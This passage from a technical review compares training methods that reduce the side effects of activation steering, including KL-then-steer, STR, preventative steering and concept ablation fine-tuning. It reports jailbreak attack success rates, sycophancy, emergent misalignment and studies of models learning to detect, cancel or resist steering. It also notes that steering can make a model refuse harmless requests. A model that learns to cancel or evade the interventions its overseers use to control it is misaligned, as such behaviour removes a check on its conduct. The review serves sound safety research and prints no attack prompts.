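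Rank-1 DPO with steering but without KL-then-steer had the lowest jailbreak ASR, 7.7%. The merged version was slightly more helpful but had a higher jailbreak ASR. For the rank-128 models, steering beyond −0.125 did not reduce ASR further. Stickland and colleagues suggest this may be because the steering data resembled the DPO data.

### How much damage did the training prevent?

The KTS models often start with a higher MT-Bench score before any steering, and that inflates their apparent tolerance of it. Subtracting each model's steered score from its own unsteered score gives a more direct measure of what steering cost:

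| Steering | MT-Bench loss without KTS | MT-Bench loss with KTS |
|---|---|---|
| Against jailbreaks, k = −0.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Against jailbreaks, k = −0.75 | 1.86 | 1.46 |
| Against jailbreaks, rank-128 DPO, k = −0.125 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Against jailbreaks, rank-1 DPO, k = −0.125 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Against sycophancy, k = −1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Against sycophancy, k = −1.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Only the first two rows show a sizeable benefit. KL-then-steer prevented more than half of the drop in score at −0.5 and about a fifth at −0.75. In the DPO rows, steering lowered scores by about the same amount with or without KL-then-steer, so the merged models scored better because they started higher. The same is true of the sycophancy vector at −1.5. The evidence that protection carries over to a new vector therefore comes mainly from TruthfulQA accuracy rather than MT-Bench.

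This calculation may understate the benefit of KL-then-steer. The KTS model's unsteered score of 6.63 was the highest of the four settings and was probably somewhat high by chance, which makes the later loss look bigger. Each comparison in the table also involves four noisy scores. Based on Zhu and colleagues' figures, the margin of error on a difference between two losses could be ±0.30 to ±0.54 if the errors were independent. Using the same 80 questions each time should shrink that margin, but calculating by how much would require the individual ratings.

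### The 44% figure

According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreak attacks compared with the original model, while keeping helpfulness almost on par. The original model's attack success rate (ASR) was 20.3%, so preventing 44% of attacks would lower it to about 11.4%, but no row in the published tables has that value. The rank-128 combination of KTS, DPO and steering has an ASR of 13.5%, which means it prevents 33% of attacks, while the rank-1 combination prevents 48%, with an ASR of 10.6%. The closest match is the first system prompt, which prevents 43%, but it isn't the paper's method and its MT-Bench score was 3.54.

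The abstract of the NeurIPS workshop version repeats the 44%. The best replacement is probably 33%, because the rank-128 combination scored 6.30 on MT-Bench, reasonably close to the original's 6.53, while the rank-1 combination scored 6.10.

The conclusion has a similar problem, except that its figure appears too low. It reports a 45% reduction in the KTS model's preference for user-suggested answers, but the table implies reductions of 49% at k = −1 and 68% at k = −1.5, relative to the unsteered KTS model. The drop at k = −1.5 is 46 percentage points, so the 45% may be a percentage-point difference mislabeled as a percentage.

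### Steering only the suspicious prompts

Stickland and colleagues also tried leaving the model unsteered whenever a classifier judged the prompt safe. They tested two classifiers, a logistic probe that reads the model's own activations and Llama Guard 2, a separate safety model. With k = −0.5, the results were:

| Model | Classifier | Jailbreak ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 19.3% | 6.05 |
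| Original | Probe | 19.6% | 6.43 |
| Original | Llama Guard 2 | 20.0% | 6.53 |
| KTS | None | 17.7% | 6.43 |
| KTS | Probe | 19.6% | 6.59 |
| KTS | Llama Guard 2 | 19.2% | 6.63 |

Llama Guard 2 classified all 80 MT-Bench questions as safe, so steering never ran and both models kept their unsteered scores. The probe wrongly flagged about 16 of the questions (20%), so it gives a better idea of how KL-then-steer (KTS) helps when a classifier makes mistakes. With the probe, the original model lost 0.10 points and the KTS model lost 0.04, a difference too small to mean much.

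Both classifiers also weakened the defence, because they flagged only 67% and 70% of the jailbreak benchmark as unsafe, partly through error and partly because some of the questions are not clearly harmful. With either classifier, steering the original model reduced jailbreaks by less than one percentage point. For an operator with a good classifier, KL-then-steer helps only on the clean prompts that the classifier wrongly flags.

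### What the tests leave out

None of the published tables includes the KL divergence between steered and unsteered answers, even though the training minimises it. MT-Bench measures how good an answer is, so a steered model could give different advice, drop a caveat or adopt another tone and still get the same grade.

An average score can also hide which outputs steering damages. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a study of steering against social bias, found that in fine-tuned models steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and that aggregate measures hid this. Ong and colleagues observe that researchers usually check side effects on a small, hand-picked set of measures. MT-Bench and TruthfulQA are such a set. A vector against jailbreaks seems likely to make a model refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and a general test of helpfulness contains few such requests.

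Llama-2-chat-7B dates from 2023 and is far weaker than current models. A larger model might tolerate steering better, leaving less for the training to fix, or it might have more abilities for steering to damage. Stickland and colleagues present steering as a supplement to fine-tuning, since even their best combination left the ASR above 10%, and they advise against the method where avoiding failure is crucial.

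There appears to be no published replication of KL-then-steer on another model, and no later comparison that uses it as a baseline. Yang and colleagues' catalogue of 33 steering methods doesn't include it, perhaps because the catalogue covers ways of constructing an intervention and KL-then-steer changes the model instead. It is more surprising that Yu and colleagues don't cite it, since they also train part of a model in advance to limit the side effects of steering. They compared three ways of fitting a steering vector, with and without that training. Stickland and colleagues have released their code, and the training is short, so a replication on a small current model would take fairly little work and compute.

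## Why does steering still work after the model has been trained to ignore it?

A model that cancelled every steering vector would have the lowest possible KL-then-steer loss. But steering would then have no effect on its answers, so it couldn't be used against jailbreaks. Stickland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond that the training prompts come from a general question-and-answer dataset, which jailbreak prompts fall outside. On this account, the model learns to cancel the vector on ordinary questions but not on jailbreaks.

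### What the loss penalises

For weak steering, the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered predictions is approximately

D ≈ ½ k² vᵀJᵀFJv

Here k is the steering strength, v is the steering vector and ᵀ marks a transpose. J is the derivative of the logits with respect to the activation. For Llama-2 it has 32,000 rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and 4,096 columns, one per number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes as one of those numbers changes, so Jv lists how fast each logit changes as k increases. F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p lists the next-token probabilities and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For any list of logit changes u, uᵀFu is the variance of u under p, so the formula is another form of the half-variance rule from Entesari and colleagues.

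In the earlier example, p = (0.8, 0.2), so the rows of F are (0.16, −0.16) and (−0.16, 0.16). Raising the first logit by 0.5 makes kJv = (0.5, 0), so the variance is 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04. The formula's estimate is half of that, 0.02 nats, which is close to the exact values of 0.016 and 0.018. KL-then-steer adds vectors at 21 layers, and the formula still applies if v and J cover all of them.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, used the same reasoning to decide how strongly to steer a model toward shorter chains of thought. They put the unsteered distribution first in the divergence, unlike in KL-then-steer, but the order matters little for small pushes. They proved that the divergence is at most a quarter of the squared length of the logit change. In the example, that limit is 0.0625 nats, about three times the true value.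 They also added terms for curvature, because J changes as the activation moves.

Their target was a divergence of at most 0.001 nats. If we ignore curvature, that bound allows a logit change of length 0.06, far smaller than the 0.5 in the example. Steering that lowers Llama-2's MT-Bench score by more than a point almost certainly changes the logits by much more. At such strengths, the formula helps explain what the training is meant to reduce, but it estimates the remaining drift poorly.

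Still, a similar approximation has been accurate for fairly large changes. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) halved the activity of 8,000 neurons at a time, and almost all of the predicted divergences were within 20% of the measured ones. In a separate test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, interventions that caused more divergence on general text tended to harm general ability more. Scaling neurons differs from adding vectors at 21 layers, so these results support using the formula here only indirectly.

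Both J and F depend on the input. KL-then-steer averages the loss over clean inputs and training vectors, so it directly reduces the effect of those vectors on those inputs. The effect of steering with a different vector or on a different input depends on how the weight changes generalise.

### A two-feature illustration

A made-up example with two features shows how steering could still work on jailbreaks. Suppose the effect of steering on an input x is θ·φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of how strongly the input has each feature and θ is a list of how strongly steering acts through each one. At first θ = (1, 1), and every clean input has φ = (1, 0).

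Training reduces the squared effect on clean inputs. Since they lack the second feature, only the first number in θ changes, and θ moves to (0, 1). The results for four kinds of input are:

| Input | φ | Effect before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean question | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Jailbreak | (0.2, 1) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Jailbreak that resembles clean data | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.4 |
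| Input where the features oppose each other | (−0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The typical jailbreak keeps 1.0 of its original 1.2, while the one that shares more with clean data keeps only a third. In the last row, training strengthens steering by removing an effect that opposed it. Such opposing effects also occur in real models. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work by Tan and colleagues in which mean-difference vectors shifted behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

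Real training data is unlikely to be so uniform. Suppose 1% of the training inputs have φ = (0, 1) and the rest have (1, 0). Under plain gradient descent, the second number in θ shrinks 99 times more slowly than the first, so when the first has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the second is still at about 95%. A few unusual prompts would therefore do little harm unless training lasted a very long time.

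Real networks may be much more sensitive than that. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to remove refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful prompts from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which about 0.1% of the examples were refusals, and the rate rose to 61%. The models already had the ability to refuse, which may be why so few examples had such a large effect. KL-then-steer uses a different loss, but a developer who wants to keep a vector useful against jailbreaks should probably check the training data for anything that resembles a jailbreak.

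### Pushes that cost little on clean data

Steering could also still work even if the model doesn't treat jailbreaks differently. The loss weights each logit change by the token's probability, so steering can raise the logit of a very unlikely token considerably while barely increasing the loss.

Training on ordinary questions barely penalises some steering effects that matter a lot on jailbreak prompts. Suppose steering raises the logit of "Sorry" as the first word of an answer by 2. On an ordinary question where "Sorry" has a probability of 0.0001, the probability rises to about 0.0007, and the loss at that position is only about 0.0008 nats. On a jailbreak prompt where "Sorry" starts with a probability of 0.3, the same increase in the logit raises the probability to 0.76, so the model will usually begin with an apology. Removing this effect would greatly weaken the defence, but training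 on ordinary questions puts very little pressure on the model to remove it.

This follows from the loss, but nobody seems to have checked whether it happens in a KTS model. A simple check would be to measure how much steering raises the logits of refusal words on clean prompts. If the model has learned to cancel the vector on ordinary questions, those logits should barely move. If they still rise about as much as in the original model, training left the vector's effect in place because it added too little to the loss.

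Both explanations could be partly right, but they have different implications for other uses of steering, because a push that adds little to the training loss can persist through training only if the behaviour it encourages is very unlikely on clean data. Refusal fits that description well. A vector that changed the tone or length of ordinary answers would add substantially to the loss from the start.

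### What the KTS results support

At k = −0.75, steering kept nearly all its effect on attacks in the KTS model while doing less damage to ordinary answers, as Stickland and colleagues' account predicts. It lowered the jailbreak success rate by 2.8 points in the KTS model and 2.7 in the original, and the prefill rate by 16 and 18 points respectively, but the drop in MT-Bench score was about a fifth smaller in the KTS model. These results suggest that training did not weaken the vector's effect by the same fraction on every input. If it had, steering the KTS model would be equivalent to steering the original with a smaller k, and the trade-off would be no better.

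The results at −0.5 are less clear. Steering lowered the prefill rate by two percentage points in the KTS model (one request out of 50) and six in the original (three out of 50). Training also fell far short of cancelling the effects of steering on clean inputs, since strong steering still made the KTS model much less helpful. Steering may therefore still work after training partly because the model never learned to ignore it very well.

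The sycophancy results fit the account less well than they first appear to. Multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer resemble ordinary questions much more than jailbreaks do, so if only the input mattered, steering should have lost more of its effect on them than on jailbreaks. Steering lost none of its effect on these questions, and even on questions without a suggested answer, it raised the KTS model's accuracy more than the original model's.

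A likely reason is that the vector was unfamiliar to the model. It came from multiple-choice answers, which have little in common with the training sentences about crime or anger, so training may have barely changed its effect on any kind of input. That would also explain why steering at k = −1.5 lowered the KTS model's MT-Bench score about as much as the original model's. It would not explain why the KTS model was more accurate when steered.

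If this is right, choosing the training vectors involves a trade-off. Steering with a later vector that closely resembles them changes answers on clean data less, but risks losing some of the vector's intended effect. A very different vector should keep both its intended effect and its side effects.

### Where the cancellation could be

The LoRA in KL-then-steer changes only the key and value matrices, which limits how the model could have learned to cancel a steering vector. Keys help determine which earlier tokens the model reads from, and values determine what it copies from them.

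Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how refusal vectors act inside three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Keeping the attention scores, which depend on the keys, as they were without steering weakened its effect by only 8.83% on average. Removing the vector's direct contribution through the attention values weakened the effect by 47%, and removing its direct contribution to the feed-forward layers weakened it by 45%. If Llama-2 works similarly, training is more likely to have cancelled the vector in the value matrices than in the key matrices.

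But a cancellation there would be hard to confine to ordinary questions. Cheng and colleagues show that the direct contribution through the values is the same for every input, apart from a scaling factor. Steering adds the same vector at every token, so this contribution doesn't depend on which tokens the model reads from. A value matrix that blocked the vector on a question about tennis would therefore also block it on a jailbreak.

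The account can be right only if the training worked less directly, perhaps by changing how later layers combine the vector's effect with the content of the prompt. One could check this from the weights alone by passing the harmlessness vector through each attention head's value and output matrices before and after training. If the vector's contribution had shrunk considerably, much of the cancellation would apply to every prompt, which would be evidence against the account.

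### Models trained to detect steering

Training a model on steered activations can make it easier to steer. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found this in a related experiment, which fine-tuned seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and, if so, which concept it stood for. The training used 500 concepts, along with random vectors and unsteered prompts for which the correct response was that nothing was there. The best model detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, and none of the models raised a false alarm on clean prompts.

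They then steered five of the models toward particular wrong answers on 150 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions. The last two columns show how often each model gave the intended wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths:

| Model | Detection rate after training | Wrong answers, original model | Wrong answers, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
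| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five became easier to steer, by 4 to 25 points, so a model can learn to detect a vector without learning to cancel it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that resistance would probably require training the model to answer correctly despite the vector. KL-then-steer nearly does this.

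Part of the increase comes from the scoring. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced garbled text, which didn't count as the intended wrong answer. For Qwen 2.5 32B at the highest strength, 55% of the original model's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent, so more of their responses could count as the wrong answer. Training with steering may therefore let a vector produce its intended effect with less garbling, which could also have helped the KTS model on the sycophancy test.

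The fine-tuning also damaged the models more generally. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Damaged models may be easier to steer for reasons unrelated to detection. The study is therefore good evidence that detecting steering doesn't make a model resist it, but weak evidence about what KL-then-steer does inside a model.

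Its results on unfamiliar vectors are more useful here. The trained Gemma model detected 64% to 96% of vectors from methods whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more with the vectors used in training. When the similarity was below 0.3, it detected at most 9%, even though the vectors were equally long. If cancellation generalises in the same way, KL-then-steer would offer little protection against a vector that points in a new direction. This fits the sycophancy test, where it only weakly protected MT-Bench scores.

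Some models resist steering without special training. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. Llama-3.3-70B stopped, started again and gave a better answer in 3.8% of trials, while the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful. KL-then-steer is unlikely to teach this recovery because it trains on prewritten answers.

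### Measuring the cancellation

No one appears to have published a measurement of the cancellation inside a KTS model. Stickland and colleagues measured answers and attack success rates, and several mechanisms could explain those results.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) provide the closest measurement in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained models on preference data that weakened refusal of harmful requests, and tried to counter this by keeping a refusal vector active on the preferred responses during training. Steering the trained models with the same vector, at various strengths, affected refusal less than it had before training. A new vector computed from the trained model was also weaker than the original had been, but the loss was smaller. Part of the original vector's loss therefore came from a change in the direction that represents refusal.

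Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model learned to bypass the vector because the data trained it towards the opposite of the behaviour they wanted to strengthen. The vector remained more usable when they steered the rejected responses instead. This shows that training with a vector active can weaken its effect, even on the behaviour it is meant to control. But preference training differs enough from KL-then-steer that the size of the effect may not carry over.

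Measuring the same thing in a KTS model would require comparing the drift on clean and jailbreak prompts before and after training. Xiong and colleagues have already plotted the KL divergence token by token for harmless and harmful requests, so the method exists. If the account is right, training should reduce the drift a lot on clean prompts and much less on jailbreaks, with intermediate prompts in between. Similar reductions on both would count against it.

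The measurement has to include the logits as well as how far the activations extend along the steering vector, because a KTS model might carry the full vector through its middle layers and compensate for it elsewhere. In Glass and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal but restored only about 0.4% of what the edit had removed from the weights, so the models had recovered the behaviour by another route.

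The most direct experiment would be to train a second KTS model with jailbreak prompts mixed into the clean data. If steering had survived because those prompts were unfamiliar, or because a push toward refusal barely changed the answers to ordinary prompts, it should then lose much of its effect on jailbreaks. If it still worked as well, that would be evidence against both explanations.

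## What other kinds of training make steering less disruptive?

Supervised Transcoder Replacement (STR; Yu et al., September 2026) has a loss term, absent from KL-then-steer, that keeps steering effective. Preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning instead change the model's activations during fine-tuning so that the finished model needs no steering.

### How STR works

Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feed-forward part, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). STR replaces the MLP at one layer and freezes everything else. The replacement is a transcoder, which approximates the MLP using a much longer list of intermediate numbers, few of which are active for any one token. For an input x, it computes

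z = φ(xA + a)

y = zB + b

Here z is the long list, φ is a function that sets most of its entries to zero, and y is the output that goes back to the rest of the model. Training adjusts the matrices A and B and the offsets a and b. For Llama-3.1-8B, z has 131,072 entries, of which 128 are active at a time, and for the two Gemma models in the experiments, it has 65,536 entries.

Yu and colleagues chose this design because a single neuron in an ordinary MLP often responds to several unrelated concepts, so changing it to steer one concept also affects the others. In a longer, sparser list, concepts share entries less. They steer by adding a vector to only 256 entries of z, which they select beforehand by comparing examples of the target behaviour with counterexamples.

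Training adjusts the transcoder together with an auxiliary steering vector, using the sum of three losses with equal weights:

1. With steering on, the model should show the target behaviour. The loss is −ln U, where U is the probability of the wanted answer out of two options.
2. With steering on, its predictions on a set of protected prompts should match the original model's. The loss is the KL divergence.
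3. With steering off, its predictions should match the original's on the target prompts, the protected prompts and general text. The loss is again the KL divergence, averaged over the three.

Yu and colleagues then freeze the transcoder, discard the auxiliary vector and fit an ordinary steering method to the new model. They can fit it in the usual way because the protection is already in the transcoder.

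In the experiments, the target behaviour was corrigibility, a preference for accepting correction or modification. The protected prompts were harmful requests from the safety dataset SALAD-Bench. The unsteered models complied with only 2–5% of a held-out set of these requests.

### How STR differs from KL-then-steer

The two methods protect different prompts. KL-then-steer keeps ordinary conversations stable under steering and leaves harmful requests out of its training. STR did the opposite in these experiments. General text appeared only in its third loss, with steering off, so nothing in the training discouraged the vector from changing an answer about algebra or travel. A developer could add ordinary conversations to the protected prompts, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

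STR also takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction to KL-then-steer, so it penalizes lost refusals less. Suppose steering lowers the probability that an answer begins with a refusal from 0.999 to 0.3. If the only alternative is to comply, the loss is about 1.2 nats in STR's direction and about 4.2 in KL-then-steer's. Yu and colleagues don't compare the two directions, so it is unclear whether the choice affects the results.

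Training this single block involves roughly 16 times as many weights as KL-then-steer trained by adding LoRA to every layer of Llama-2-chat-7B. Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers, so the block's A and B together contain about 1.07 billion weights.

The most important practical difference is that a developer can reuse a KL-then-steer model for different behaviours, whereas an STR model is built for one, because the target behaviour determines both its first loss and the choice of 256 entries. Yu and colleagues fitted three steering methods to each transcoder, but all three steered toward corrigibility. Stickland and colleagues used one KL-then-steer model against both jailbreaks and sycophancy, without having to specify either in advance.

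### STR on unseen safety datasets

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets they had not used in training: HarmBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. They measured target utility as the average probability of the corrigible answer on 716 two-option questions. These are the results for supervised steering vectors, which start as a difference of means and then undergo training to increase that probability:

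| Model | ASR, original unsteered | ASR, original steered | ASR, STR steered | Utility, original unsteered | Utility, original steered | Utility, STR steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.44% | 42.46% | 14.42% | 77.11% | 79.74% | 79.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.16% | 20.37% | 15.36% | 76.71% | 74.10% | 84.73% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.92% | 34.97% | 12.91% | 73.15% | 82.02% | 84.13% |

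On both Gemma models, STR removed about nine-tenths of the increase in attack success rate that steering had caused, a reduction of 24 to 32 points on the smaller model and 19 to 25 on the larger (95% confidence intervals). Steering harmed Llama's refusals much less, so STR had less to repair. Llama's clearer gain was in utility, because the supervised vector had made the original model less corrigible on the test questions.

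STR gave similar reductions in attack success rate with plain difference-of-means vectors, from 45.85% to 14.49% on Gemma-3-4B, 25.82% to 14.41% on Llama and 32.77% to 12.29% on Gemma-3-12B. It helped less with OPIUM, which already includes protection when fitting the vector. On Llama, STR lowered OPIUM's attack success rate by only 0.86 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

Steering the STR model gave lower target utility than steering the original in five of the nine comparisons. On Gemma-3-4B, utility was lower with all three methods, by 0.16 to 1.32 points, though each interval includes zero. On Llama, it was 0.91 points lower with the difference-of-means vector and 0.57 lower with OPIUM, and both intervals exclude zero.

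Some of the losses were larger than these averages. With supervised vectors on Gemma-3-4B, utility rose from 61% to 65% on one of the four groups of questions but fell on the other three, most sharply (from 45% to 36%) on questions about accepting a change of goals. The unsteered original model scored 39% on those questions, so the STR model was less willing to accept a new goal when steered toward corrigibility than the original was without steering. However, there were only 24 such questions.

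Some of the apparent target control was also present without steering. With steering off, the STR version of Gemma-3-4B already had a utility of 78.50%, compared with 77.11% for the original. Turning on the supervised vector added only 1.1 points in the STR model but 2.6 in the original. On Gemma-3-12B, it added 5.9 points in the STR model and 8.9 in the original. Training had made the Gemma models less responsive to the vector. It had also made them slightly more corrigible with steering off, even though the third loss discourages such changes.

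Steering in the Gemma transcoders may also have been weaker than its nominal strength, which would by itself reduce the harm. Most of their entries are zero for any given token, and entries cannot go below zero, so pushing those entries down does nothing. Yu and colleagues used only one steering strength and did not train a transcoder without the protection loss. Testing several strengths or adding that control would help show how much of the improvement came from the protection. The drop in attack success rate is too large to dismiss, but the experiments don't yet explain it.

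### Steering during fine-tuning instead

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering in their work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate (state invented facts). It is meant for datasets that would teach a model something useful along with an unwanted trait. During fine-tuning, the developer adds that trait's vector to the activations, which pushes the model toward the trait. After training, the developer removes the vector.

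Steering a model toward an unwanted trait during fine-tuning can reduce how much of the trait its weights learn. Suppose the original model has a trait level of 0 and the training data reflect a level of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model reaches 3. If the steering vector already supplies 3, the weights need not change, and removing the vector after training returns the model to 0. If the vector supplies 5, the weights must shift the trait level by −2 to compensate, so removing the vector leaves the model with less of the trait than it had originally.

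The method's developers tested it on learning new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training data ended, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. A model that learns to state facts it did not previously know may also become readier to make things up, and hallucination did increase. They then chose the steering strengths that brought hallucination back to its original level:

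| Training | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 93% |
| Plain fine-tuning, then steering in use | 37% |
| Steering during fine-tuning | 79% |

Steering after training removed more than half of what the model had learned and substantially lowered its accuracy on MMLU. Steering during training lowered accuracy on the new facts by 14 points and left MMLU largely unchanged. This is probably because the vector for hallucination overlaps with whatever the model uses to state unfamiliar facts. Subtracting the vector when the model is used would then suppress both, while adding it during training would let the weights adapt to its presence or absence only as far as the data require.

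In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers to examine how this works. They measured whether the gradient, which determines how training changes the model, pushed the activations toward or away from the "evil" vector. It pushed them toward the vector without preventative steering, but away from it when the vector was added. The arithmetic above predicts this reversal when the vector supplies more of the trait than the data reflect.

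They then reversed that part of the gradient without steering. After one pass through the malicious data, the model scored 0.5 out of 100 for evil, compared with 90.0 after ordinary training. The reversal can therefore prevent a model from learning the trait. But it doesn't fully explain preventative steering, because removing that part of the gradient while the vector was active only weakened the protection.

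The arithmetic is also too simple to predict how strong the steering must be. The training loss was lowest at a steering strength of 0.75, which suggests that the vector was supplying about as much of the trait as the data reflected. But at a strength of 1 the finished model still scored 63.3 for evil, and reducing that score to 2.8 required a strength of 9.

### What preventative steering disturbs

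Such strong steering also prevents the model from learning things the developer wants it to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by putting all the malicious answers in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals and it scored 91.9 for evil. Preventative steering at a strength of 2 lowered the evil score to 37.5, but only 50.8% of the text was in capitals. At a strength of 3 or more, steering prevented nearly all the evil behaviour but stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

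*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off on a more practical problem. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Across four datasets, preventative steering reduced this wider misbehaviour by an average of 96.6%, but its effect on the narrow task varied widely. The model produced flawed code about as often as after ordinary fine-tuning (51%), but gave bad legal advice in 4% of cases, compared with 23% after ordinary fine-tuning.

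Steering during training worked much worse with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. Training with an evil vector active at a strength of 1 left accuracy at 66%, and at a strength of 5 accuracy fell to 38%. Steering probably left the model with few good answers to learn from, because in reinforcement learning it learns from answers it writes itself. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because its answers come from the dataset, which steering can't change.

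Kaczér and colleagues also tried penalising the KL divergence between the model in training and the original. This reduced wider misbehaviour by about 91%, but stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols. On the three versions of that task in which symbols had new meanings, the model scored 0–1% with the penalty, 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 32–39% with preventative steering. KL-then-steer avoids this problem because its training isn't meant to teach the model anything new.

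The method can change behavior that standard ability tests don't measure. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three models while fine-tuning them on hallucinated answers. MMLU accuracy stayed within a range of about five points on each model, and the text remained coherent. Yet the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 61% to 22% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 6% on Qwen2.5-14B. Hallucination, which the steering was meant to prevent, was still at 70% or more on all three.

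The vector increased refusals of harmful requests, which may be welcome, but it changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector partly reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models much more compliant. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests in XSTest, another safety test, rose from 42% to 59%, while the score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

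An operator can switch off ordinary steering if it affects refusal, but preventative steering leaves any side effects in the weights, and removing them requires more training. The finished model takes less compute to run and is simpler to test because it behaves the same way for every request, but the developer has to find the side effects before release.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

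Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) uses directional ablation where preventative steering uses addition. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. The developer identifies directions that stand for an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

The columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for each direction. With a single direction b, this subtracts (b·h)b. Because the removal is part of the model's computation, it also removes the gradient along those directions, so the earlier layers can't learn to use them. The developer stops removing the directions once training ends.

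To find the directions, Casademunt and colleagues first fine-tuned a model in the ordinary way and compared its activations with the original model's. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the differences varied most. They then read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each direction and picked the directions related to misalignment. Some of the directions they picked responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features.

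When models were fine-tuned on insecure code, CAFT with principal components reduced misalignment on general questions by a factor of 18 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 for Mistral-Small-24B. The models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples also reduces misalignment, but the CAFT models were much less misaligned than models trained that way with the same level of code vulnerability.

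They also tested CAFT on misleading cues that appeared in every training example. In one task, a model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, but the correct answers in the training data always matched gender stereotypes about professions. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to follow the stereotype. In some of these tasks, ablating the relevant features raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% on questions that reversed the cue. The method failed when the concepts were hard to separate, as with two kinds of grammar question.

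Adding a concept and removing it can both prevent a model from learning it. One reason is that if ordinary activations have a negative component along a misaligned direction, setting that component to zero moves the activations toward misalignment, as preventative steering does.

Casademunt and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the two effects of ablation. For one model, removing the directions from the activations but leaving the gradient intact worked nearly as well as full CAFT. For the other, this had no effect, while removing the directions only from the gradient achieved most of CAFT's effect. So CAFT sometimes works like preventative steering, and sometimes by blocking gradients that training would otherwise follow. It is not yet possible to predict which will happen.

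The broadest comparison is *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which ran nine tests in which the training data contained both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. On average, preventative steering gave a better trade-off than CAFT between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking changed considerably from one test to another. The paper's version of CAFT also differed from the original recipe, because it took its directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait.

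### What each method needs

All of these methods require access to a model's weights and activations, so a customer who only exchanges text with a model can't use them. A company that sells fine-tuning could apply preventative steering to its customers' training runs. Computing the vector took less than one GPU-hour for the models that Kaczér and colleagues tested.

| Method | When steering or ablation happens | What the developer needs | Weights that change |
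|---|---|---|---|
| KL-then-steer | In use | Ordinary conversations and sentences sorted by concept | Key and value matrices, through LoRA |
| STR | In use | A transcoder, examples of the target behaviour, prompts to protect and general text | One MLP |
| Preventative steering | During fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data and a vector for the unwanted trait | Those the fine-tuning changes |
| CAFT | During fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data, directions for the unwanted concept and someone to interpret them | Those the fine-tuning changes |

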